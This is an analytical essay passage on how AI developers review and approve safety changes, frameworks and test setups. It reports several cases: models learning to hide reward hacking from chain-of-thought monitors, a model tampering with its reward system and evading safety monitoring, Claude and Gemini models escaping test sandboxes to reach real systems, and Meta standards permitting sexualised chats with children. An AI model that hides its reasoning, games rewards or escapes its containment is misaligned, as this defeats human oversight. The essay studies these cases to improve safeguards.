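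Unlike the testers of GPT-4o, the critics of adult mode could cite a number. They also had investors' support, and OpenAI was abandoning other projects that week, including its Sora video app. Outsiders cannot tell whether the advisers' objection would have been enough without this support.

### What Meta's chatbot standards allowed

At Meta, the written policy itself was faulty. *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal document of more than 200 pages, defined which chatbot answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. A Reuters report, reproduced in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, made its contents public.

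The standards allowed chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations and to comment on a child's attractiveness. One answer listed as acceptable was addressed to an eight-year-old. The standards prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable, but chatbots could help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. They could also write a false story about a living person's health if they included a disclaimer that it was untrue.

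Answers that the document called acceptable were not necessarily ideal. Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz said in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025) that the document set the minimum standard below which Meta would correct the model. If a chatbot flirted with a child within those limits, a contractor following the standards had no reason to mark the answer as wrong, so training would leave the behaviour in place.

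According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibited sexualised content about children. He admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta left unchanged other passages that Reuters had raised and declined to release the revised document.

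### How several departments could approve the same passage

Meta's account does not explain how an error got past so many approvers. They may have read the passages and accepted them, or approved the 200-page document without reading every example. Someone may also have added the examples after the approval. The *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots* (2025) from Senator Markey's office asked how Meta approved the document and added examples, but Meta does not appear to have published an answer.

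If three departments each had an even chance of stopping a bad passage, independently of one another, all three would let it through one time in eight. Several such passages got through, which suggests a shared cause rather than bad luck. Each department may have assumed that another had checked the examples, or all of them may have been following the same direction from senior managers.

Some evidence suggests there was pressure from above. Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026) describes internal Meta messages that New Mexico's attorney general filed in January 2026 in a lawsuit against the company. In January 2024 Meta's head of child safety policy objected to letting adults create romantic chatbots that posed as minors, and the global head of safety agreed. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, also thought the approach to sexualised companions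 was unwise. In March 2024 an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls, but that the AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive.

Meta says the attorney general selected documents to give a false picture. None of the documents cited was a message from Zuckerberg, and one employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to bar romantic chatbots posing as minors, as well as explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers. The messages concern the chatbot products, so they don't show whether anyone objected to the wording of the standards. But they show that some people at Meta saw the danger to children well before Reuters did.

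Meta has since tightened its rules. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* describes new guidelines for contractors. In October 2025, about 19 months after the message about the rejected parental controls, Mosseri and Wang announced that parents would be able to switch off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters (*Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, 2025). In January 2026 Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to those characters worldwide while it built a new version. It added alerts for parents when a teenager's chats suggest a risk of suicide (ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026). By October, parents could also see the topics of chats in the Meta AI app, though not the conversations, according to *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026).

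### Would another signature have helped?

Both companies already had several reviewers, so one more would probably not have made much difference. At OpenAI, another manager would have seen the same good scores and vague warning. At Meta, another department might have skipped the same pages. The table compares an extra signature with three alternatives. Its entries are judgements based on public information.

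| Measure | OpenAI's update | Meta's standards |
|---|---|---|
| One more approver with the same information | Probably not | Probably not, unless the approver read every example |
| A test for the specific harm | Probably | Not if the test used the standards to mark answers |
| A reviewer with power to block | Probably, if willing to act on a vague concern | Only if senior managers could not overrule the reviewer |
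| Outside review before use | Possibly | Probably |

OpenAI could have delayed the release for a few days and tested HH for sycophancy to check the experts' impression. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two public sets of test questions. But OpenAI has not published a sycophancy score for HH, so nobody outside the company can be sure the model would have failed. A test that only compared HH with the previous version could also have understated the problem, because that version was sycophantic too.

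Testing would have been less useful at Meta, because a test needs a definition of a bad answer and the standards that defined one were themselves wrong. A chatbot that flirted with a child in a way the standards permitted would have passed. To catch the problem, someone had to compare the standards with another source, such as the law or Meta's other child-safety policies, which Meta says the standards contradicted.

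The case for a power to block starts from the difference between advisory and blocking review. A manager can overrule an advisory reviewer, while a blocking reviewer's refusal stops the change. The simple formula for incidents assumed that companies fix every fault their reviewers find. Without that assumption, it becomes:

incidents = number of changes × share faulty × (1 − detection rate × share of detected faults that the company acts on)

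In the earlier example, a company made 20 faulty changes a year and its reviewers detected half of them. If managers act on only half of the warnings, 15 incidents remain. Adding a reviewer who raises the detection rate to 65% cuts incidents to 13.5. Giving the existing reviewers power to block changes instead, so that the company acts on 90% of warnings, cuts them to 11. If managers already acted on 90% of warnings, the extra reviewer would help more, cutting incidents from 11 to 8.3. The April update looks more like the case where managers act on only half of the warnings, since the testers had noticed something.

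The formula leaves out the harmless updates that a veto would block. Suppose a company prepares 20 updates, two of them harmful, and its testers feel uneasy about both of those and six of the others. A veto would stop eight updates to prevent two incidents. OpenAI has not said how often its testers had doubts about updates that turned out well. A company could lose fewer good updates by letting a tester's doubt delay a release until someone has tested for the suspected problem, rather than cancel it. Reviewers also need protection from senior managers, as the disputes at Meta suggest, and from incentives to approve launches they would gain from.

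Outside review has the clearest result in Meta's case, because the company removed the passages within weeks of a Reuters reporter asking about them. That depended on the reporter seeing the document. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual roleplay with users of all ages, but the passages were still in the standards in August. Reuters read them only after Meta had used them in training. An outside reviewer who saw them before then might have prevented the harm, but Meta would have had to invite the reviewer and accept their conclusions.

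### Why successful reviews rarely become public

These cases can't show how often review fails, because failures are more likely to become public than successes. A harmful change that passes review can cause an incident that users notice and reporters investigate, but a company has little reason to announce a change that its reviewers stopped. If reviewers at one company stop 90 of 100 harmful changes and those at another stop 1 of 11, each company has ten incidents. The two look the same from outside, although the first stopped 90% of harmful changes and the second 9%. Adult mode is a rare example of a stopped change that became public, which happened because Altman had announced the feature months earlier.

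The public record of warnings is also selective. After an incident, reporters and lawyers look for employees who objected, as they did at both companies. They have no reason to look for employees who objected to an update that caused no trouble. The record may therefore make internal critics seem more reliable than they are, and the case for giving them a veto is weaker than these two incidents suggest.

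## Google and Anthropic: setting errors in training and testing

At OpenAI and Meta, staff reviewed a harmful change and let it through. The problems at Google and Anthropic came from training and testing settings that nobody appears to have proposed as safety changes, so a sign-off rule limited to safety changes could easily have missed them. A broader rule would have helped only if the reviewer could spot the error.

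### Training pressure on a model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use software to scan this text for signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without properly doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a program might rewrite the test so the broken program passes.

According to thezvi's summary in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, OpenAI's March 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* found that reading a model's reasoning can catch such shortcuts far more accurately than watching only its actions. But if training rewards or penalises the reasoning itself, the model can learn to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

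Google measured this effect in a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's answers associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

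The table applies these figures to a hypothetical model that took 100 shortcuts at the start, assuming the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%.

| Shortcuts | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Even someone who read the reasoning perfectly would have missed four times as many shortcuts at the end of training as at the start. Someone who tracked only hacking-related words would have seen a 61% drop and might have concluded that the model had become more honest. Training on the reasoning therefore weakened a safety measure while making the results look better.

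The passage Cheng quotes does not mention an approval step or state whether Google trained on the reasoning deliberately or by mistake.

### Accidental training on reasoning at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic accidentally trained on the reasoning of models that it went on to use. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, it exposed the reasoning to the reward signal in about 8% of training episodes (attempts at a task) for Claude Mythos Preview. The essay reports that this error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate, earlier error had exposed the reasoning in a much smaller number of episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training.

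Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that two independent errors show Anthropic's processes were inadequate. It is also less confident that the affected model's reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes accidental training on reasoning to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its training environments, which are simulated tasks where a model practises and earns rewards. Anthropic does not say whether anyone had approved those settings.

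A reviewer could easily miss a fault of this kind. Suppose an engineer changes a training environment so that it saves the model's reasoning and answer in one file instead of two. The change looks harmless, but a grading program elsewhere in the code now reads both. To notice this, the reviewer would have to know about the grading program and check what it reads. An automatic test could catch the fault by putting a unique marker in the reasoning and raising an alarm if the marker reached the grader.

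A person could also find the error by looking at what the graders received. If 8% of episodes were exposed, a random sample of 20 would include at least one about 81% of the time. If only 0.1% were exposed, even a sample of 50 would include one about 5% of the time. Finding rare errors therefore takes software to check every episode.

OpenAI found a similar error when it built a system to detect training on reasoning and used it to scan earlier runs, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The review also examines OpenAI's evidence that this training had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, so the damage in Google's small run may not occur every time.

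### When reviewers dismissed correct warnings

Anthropic used software to check every training environment before and during training, and a person had to decide what to do about each one it flagged. By spring 2026, staff were creating environments faster than this system could check them. Reviewers also wrongly dismissed some of the software's warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

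Anthropic does not say how often reviewers wrongly dismissed warnings, but even occasional mistakes reduce the share of flaws the company acts on. For example, if the software flags 80% of flawed environments and reviewers wrongly dismiss a quarter of those warnings, the company acts on only 60% of the flaws. Without reviewers, it would act on all 80%, but it would also lose every sound environment that the software flagged by mistake. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning, which should reduce wrong dismissals but may add to the backlog.

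In April 2026 Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software, set a specification for environments and rewards, and added technical measures to reduce the risk of accidentally training on reasoning. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Each repaired environment had to be recertified before staff could use it in another training run.

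This certification resembles mandatory sign-off, although Anthropic does not say whether a person or a program gives the final approval. The company suspects that its investment in quality control prevented more serious incidents. Because Anthropic changed the software, the specification and the review process at the same time, nobody can tell how much the certification contributed.

An Anthropic experiment suggests that flaws in training environments can affect safety even when they look like ordinary engineering faults. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In later simulations, the model was willing to tamper with its own reward system and tried to get around safety monitoring. It had behaved better in the cybersecurity simulations before that training.

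### Test environments with an open internet connection

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills in environments that are supposed to be cut off from the internet. It turns off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models can do, so it relies heavily on that isolation. Some environments built by Irregular, an outside testing company, were connected to the internet, and Claude models gained access to real systems.

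Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the misconfiguration. Anthropic does not say which company was supposed to check the connection, or mention an approval step. It says both could have done more to check the connection, but it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Each company may have assumed that the other had checked, as Meta's departments may have done with the chatbot standards.

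*Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributes a similar incident at Google to a misconfiguration by its testing partner. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) identifies the partner as Irregular.

Anthropic found the fault on 23 July 2026, after a disclosure by OpenAI led it to review its own tests. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. The earliest known case dates from January, so the problem had gone unnoticed for about six months.

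A reviewer would not have found the fault by reading the prompts, which stated that the models had no internet access, as both companies believed. A reviewer who read the network settings might have noticed the open connection, but trying to open a website from inside the environment would have been a more direct test.

Checking test results was also unreliable. Anthropic usually used software to review only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. In its first search of 141,006 test runs, it found six in which a model had gained access to real systems. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of those six.

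Even that search missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth case. Anthropic discovered them in August while gathering material for outside investigators. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, according to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company found no other case as serious.

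Anthropic has asked its testing partners to:

- confirm that the environment is isolated before every evaluation;
- have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close human supervision and without internet access;
- state in the prompt what the model may and may not access;
- monitor each run as it happens and stop it if the model goes outside those limits.

Anthropic follows the same practices in its own tests. It has also built software that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It has moved high-risk tests to more strongly isolated systems. Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The new measures should limit the harm if someone gets that configuration wrong again, but they do not require a second person to approve the configuration.

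METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents, with access to transcripts and Anthropic's employees.

### How three changes to Claude Code overlapped

Users were the first to notice the changes that made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026. Besides the brevity line and the bug that cleared old reasoning, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March because long delays sometimes made the program appear frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the lower setting gave slightly less intelligent answers but much shorter waits on most tasks. Users said they preferred better answers, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

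An approver would have seen this tradeoff in the test results and could reasonably have accepted it. The bug was much harder to see, partly because an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions. Many staff were also using versions of Claude Code that differed from the public one, according to InfoQ (2026). Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

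The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic says it had trouble distinguishing early complaints from normal variation in feedback. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's outside audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that the assistant had become more likely to start editing before researching the problem. A company could run this kind of analysis itself after each change, but if several changes were live at once, it would still need to work out which one was responsible.

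Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, separately for each model, and has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review. It plans longer trial periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the model less capable, and more of its staff will use the same version as customers.

### What a reviewer could have seen

The table compares these cases. The last column is a judgement based on public information.

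| Case | Approval step mentioned | How the company found it | How long it lasted | Could a reader of the change have seen it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's training on reasoning | Not in the passage Cheng quotes | Not in that passage | Not in that passage | Only by tracing what the training signal covered |
| Anthropic's exposed reasoning | No | Not explained | Long enough to affect three models | Probably not |
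| Open connection in Anthropic's tests | No | A search of past transcripts | About six months from the first known case | Possibly, from the network settings but not the prompt |
| Claude Code's lower reasoning setting | No | User complaints | 34 days | Yes, but the reader might have agreed with it |
| Claude Code's reasoning bug | Yes, several code reviews | User complaints, then an investigation | 15 days | Yes in principle, but the reviewers missed it |
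| Claude Code's brevity line | No | Broader tests after complaints | 4 days | Probably not |

Most of these cases come from Anthropic, partly because it has published detailed accounts of them, so the table does not show that Anthropic makes more mistakes than Google.

Only the reasoning bug is known to have passed a human review of the change itself. For the other errors, it is unclear from the published accounts whether a second person checked the change and missed the fault or nobody checked it. These accounts therefore can't be used to calculate how often human approvers catch faults, and neither can the share of Facebook's incidents caused by wrong settings.

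Automatic checks had mixed results too, since Anthropic's first tests missed both the reasoning bug and the effect of the brevity line. A program can check whether reasoning reaches a grader or whether a test machine can open a website, but only if someone thinks to include that check. An approver could help by asking what the change is assumed not to affect and refusing to sign until someone has tested that assumption on the running system.

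## Who must approve changes to AI companies' safety frameworks

A developer's safety framework is a written policy that governs its settings, so one edit to the framework can loosen many settings at once. A written policy can be wrong even after several departments approve it, as happened with Meta's chatbot standards.

### The rule at each company

The table shows who must approve changes at three leading developers, based on the latest versions known in late 2026.

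| Document | Who proposes a change | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Not specified | Company leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Any of seven named officers or groups | No approver named; two boards see material changes "for oversight" |
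| Google's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Not specified | No approver named; "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the new version |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the clearest rule. Changes are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, but the Trust can't veto a change. Chief executive Dario Amodei is also a director, so he helps approve changes he proposes.

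OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach to severe risks. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different departments, oversees this approach, and the board can reverse leadership's decisions. A second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how OpenAI meets its legal duties. Its "Update and approval process" section does not make clear who approves changes or whether the two boards see them before they take effect. OpenAI is more specific about access to unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), listing approval by several people among its protections.

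Google added a governance section to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside critique, calls that section "thin" and criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

OpenAI's rules may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. It now requires monitoring when it trains its most capable models, which takes about 20% more computing power. It introduced this requirement before publishing a new framework, so a company's practice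 can be stricter than its written policy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying the existing framework to its next model on 1 September.

### OpenAI narrows its list of risks

OpenAI published its current Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. This version dropped persuasion, the risk that a model could change people's beliefs on a large scale, from the categories OpenAI tracks. It also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment, and its safeguards must remain stronger than the rival's.

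Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments. He pointed out that the new version of the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose, and that OpenAI had left this out of its list of changes.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as a sharper focus on "the specific risks that matter most", with stronger requirements for reducing them. OpenAI planned to address persuasion through its usage rules and monitoring. OpenAI does not appear to have published the Safety Advisory Group's advice on the revision, so outsiders can't tell whether the group supported it or asked for changes.

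OpenAI later restored part of the dropped category in response to European rules. Its Frontier Governance Framework covers "harmful manipulation", one of the risks listed for assessment in the EU's code of practice. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no risk tiers for it, although it does for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

### Anthropic excludes insiders from a security standard

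On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against the theft of model weights. The standard already excluded attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the amendment extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic first applied the standard eight days later, to Claude Opus 4.

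Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research criticised the company for weakening the requirement just before having to meet it. The timing looks bad, although preparing to apply a standard could also reveal that part of it is unnecessary.

Anthropic called the revision minor and published its reasons. It argued that the main danger was many people gaining access to a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of talking the model out of its restrictions) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model, so excluding them would barely change the risk. The argument's weak point is that a single thief could publish the weights, which would give everyone an unguarded copy.

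Google moved in the opposite direction 11 months later. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that the company raised the security it recommends for models with dangerous abilities in weapons, cyber or manipulation, partly to protect against insiders. Both changes were subject to internal approval or review, so a company's approval of a change is little evidence that its judgement was right.

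### Anthropic gives up a unilateral promise

The biggest amendment was version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 24 February 2026. In the 2025 policy, Anthropic had promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. In version 3.0, the company separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

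Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened.

Anthropic still promises to delay a very capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. It also publishes detailed reports on the risks of its models, and safety goals that it says are not hard commitments.

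In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, worries that other companies will use the change to justify weaker commitments of their own. But it would rather Anthropic were honest about its constraints than retain a commitment it might break. GovAI also describes a new rule that requires both the board and the Trust to approve if Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because a model adds little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. The Trust therefore has more power over that decision than over the wording of the policy.

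That rule matters because rivals' behaviour now affects safety decisions at all three companies. When Google assesses a model's remaining risk, for example, it may consider that another company has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. A safeguard can therefore become weaker in practice without any change to the framework.

Anthropic's policy required board approval for the 2025 and 2026 amendments, and both took effect. Its changelog does not record how directors voted, what the Trust advised or whether anyone changed a draft. No approver at any of the three companies is publicly known to have refused an amendment. The directors may all have found the reasons for the amendments convincing, but they also have an interest in keeping up with competitors. The European bank's risk managers, by contrast, gained nothing from a loan.

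### Changes that don't wait for the board

A company can change how a framework works without amending it, for example by changing its tests for dangerous capabilities. The first version of Anthropic's policy required the board to approve these tests in advance. Anthropic dropped this requirement in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often for advance approval to be practical.

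That month Anthropic also disclosed that it had replaced some of the tests named in its policy with tests it considered better, without amending the text. Under one reading, the policy required an amendment. The Responsible Scaling Officer still makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, so one person can settle some questions that affect safety.

Approvers can also miss ambiguous wording. Version 3.0 set a threshold for models that dramatically speed up AI research. Readers pointed out that the text could mean either doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, if the effective computing power behind AI models normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate of progress would make it grow about 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily have that effect, so a model could meet the productivity threshold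 much sooner.

Thirty-seven days after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1. Outside readers had found a fault that the company's own process had missed.

In July 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold again. If AI research would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools, but the tools kept it at its usual pace, they would have doubled progress. Under the new wording, this would not meet the threshold, because overall progress had not accelerated. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. A reviewer could agree and still ask whether the new wording delays protections that the old one would have triggered.

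### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Each breach can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

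The act doesn't specify who must approve a change. A developer must describe its internal governance but could let a single executive rewrite the framework. Because the deadline for publishing a change falls after the change takes effect, a weaker version could be in force for a month before the public sees it. Anthropic goes further by promising to publish each new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect.

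The legal duty may also not cover the documents that critics care about most. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, and Anthropic has a separate compliance framework. If either company weakened only its better-known voluntary policy, the act might not require it to give reasons. Much depends on how California applies the law. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

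New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely follows California's law, including the duty to publish material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days. It does not require a second approver either.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published on 10 July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed it. The main duties on framework changes are:

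- to keep a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed;
- to give the EU's AI Office the updated text within five business days of confirming it;
- to assess at least every 12 months whether the framework is adequate and whether the company is following it.

A signatory must also describe how it decides that an update is final. This requirement comes closer to regulating approval than either state law does. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on these models since 2 August 2026.

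These laws make changes easier to see but do not guarantee that the changes are good. METR (2025) published a template framework based mainly on the EU code, but says it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

### The EU rule that two people must verify a match

The AI Act's two-person rule applies to individual decisions, not to changes to frameworks or settings. It covers remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a wanted person's face in a crowd. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

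The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 as part of a wider delay to the act's duties on high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

The value of the second check will depend on how independent it is of the first. Suppose the software produces 100 false matches, and each officer working alone would wrongly confirm 20 of them. If the officers judge independently, both will confirm about 4. Under the nuclear engineers' formula for high dependence, both will confirm about 12. Two officers who see the same blurry photo and the same confidence score could easily be closer to high dependence. Researchers could measure the dependence if the system logged each officer's verdict separately, but because of the postponement they may not have much data until 2028.

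### Measuring approval when disasters are rare

Counting incidents can't show whether approval of framework changes works. Suppose each company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year under poor approval, and a 0.5% chance under good approval. Three companies would have a 74% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe under poor approval, and an 86% chance under good approval. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence of which kind of approval they had.

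Showing with 95% confidence that a company's annual risk of catastrophe was no more than 0.5% would take about 600 company-years without one, or 200 years for three companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, which would together need 50 years. These figures assume that the risk stays constant, which is unlikely when models change so quickly.

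Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, so its approvers have passed only eight amendments. An approver who refused one proposal in five would still approve eight in a row about 17% of the time. The changelog also lists only amendments that passed, so it would not include any that the board refused.

Other evidence could partly fill the gap. When a company publishes its reasons for a change, outsiders can test its argument, as they did with the insider exclusion. But these reasons are only useful if the company lists every change, and Adler disputed that OpenAI had done so. Marked-up copies showing every edit are harder to dispute. Anthropic provides them for several updates, but its list of versions shows none for the 2026 rewrite, where one would have been most useful to readers.

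Readers could learn more about the approvers from records of dissent. A company could publish how many amendments staff proposed, how many the board refused or altered, and whether the Trust disagreed, without revealing anything confidential about its models. None of the three companies appears to publish this information.

Anthropic asks external reviewers of its risk reports to state publicly where they disagree with its main claims. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the reviewers, which makes it harder for the company to pick lenient ones. Anthropic also commissions an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its own procedures, but this review does not cover whether the procedures reduced risk.

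Researchers could test whether amendments weaken safety frameworks by showing experts the old and new wording in random order, without the company's name or reasons, and asking which version is stricter. If the experts judged many of the board-approved versions to be weaker, companies would have to justify those changes. The test couldn't show whether a stricter version would have prevented harm.

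Smaller failures are common enough to be counted. In 2024 Anthropic admitted four kinds of lapse under its policy, including a set of evaluations finished three days late, and judged that they posed minimal risk. Its board now receives quarterly updates on staff reports of possible breaches. If the company published how many reports it received and how many it confirmed, outsiders could see whether lapses became more common after an amendment. A rise could mean more breaches or more trust in the reporting system, so outsiders would also need to know how many staff were willing to report.

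## Which safety changes to hold for approval: a worked calculation

Catastrophes are too rare to show whether a company's process for approving its safety framework works. Edits to prompts, filters and permissions are much more common, so a company can estimate how much time approving them takes and how many incidents it prevents. Holding every edit for approval can weaken review, because DORA warns that reviewers can't give risky changes enough attention when all changes go through the same process.

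### A break-even rule for one change

Approval before release is worthwhile if:

share faulty × detection rate × harm per fault > reviewer's cost + harm done while the change waits

The left side is the average harm that approval prevents. It should include only harm from faults that no other check would have caught in time. If managers overrule some warnings, the left side shrinks in proportion.

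A company can estimate what share of its changes are faulty by tracing past incidents to the changes that caused them. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes how researchers did this at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, where engineers must write a report after an incident and link the change responsible. The researchers started with 377 reports, extracted the links with a language model and had experts check those from 2024. About 5% of changes to live systems had led to an incident.

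That figure leaves out faults that Prime Video's existing checks stopped. If those checks stopped half of all faulty changes, nearly 10% of proposed changes were faulty. A company that treats its incident rate as the share of proposed changes that are faulty will therefore undervalue its existing review.

In a talk to reliability engineers, Schaevitz (2017) based harm per fault first on the number of users affected and the severity of the disruption. Schaevitz's list of harms includes lost revenue, lost user trust, broken contracts and engineers' time. An AI company would also have to count harm to people who never used its product, such as the people shown in fake sexual images made with Grok.

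The other downsides are easier to measure. Review mostly takes staff time. The harm of waiting is the hours a change waits multiplied by the harm it would have prevented, or the benefit it would have brought, per hour. DORA suggests recording waiting times separately for low-, medium- and high-risk changes. The detection rate is the hardest term to estimate, because a company has to plant faults to measure it.

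### A routine prompt edit

All the numbers in this example and the next two are invented. A shop wants its AI assistant to explain refunds more clearly. Suppose 1% of such edits are faulty and a fault does $500,000 of harm. Review takes $200 of staff time, and an eight-hour wait costs $100 in delayed benefits. Approval pays if:

0.01 × detection rate × $500,000 > $300

A detection rate of just over 6% is enough for review to prevent more harm than it costs. Even if reviewers caught only 21%, the share of unfamiliar flaws found in the code review experiment, they would prevent $1,050 of harm at a cost of $300.

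The answer depends heavily on the estimate of harm, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose 99 out of 100 faults do $10,000 of harm each and the other does $49 million. The average is still about $500,000, but if a company has had only 20 faults, there is an 82% chance that none of them was a $49 million fault. If so, the company would estimate the harm at $10,000 per fault and conclude that even perfect review isn't worth $300 per edit, because it would prevent only $100 of harm. Looking at near misses and at other companies' incidents would make this mistake less likely.

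### An urgent tightening of a filter

Now suppose people have found a way around a misuse filter and are doing $20,000 of harm an hour. An engineer writes a stricter version. It has a 4% chance of being faulty, perhaps because it blocks many legitimate requests, and a fault would again do $500,000 of harm. Approval takes six hours.

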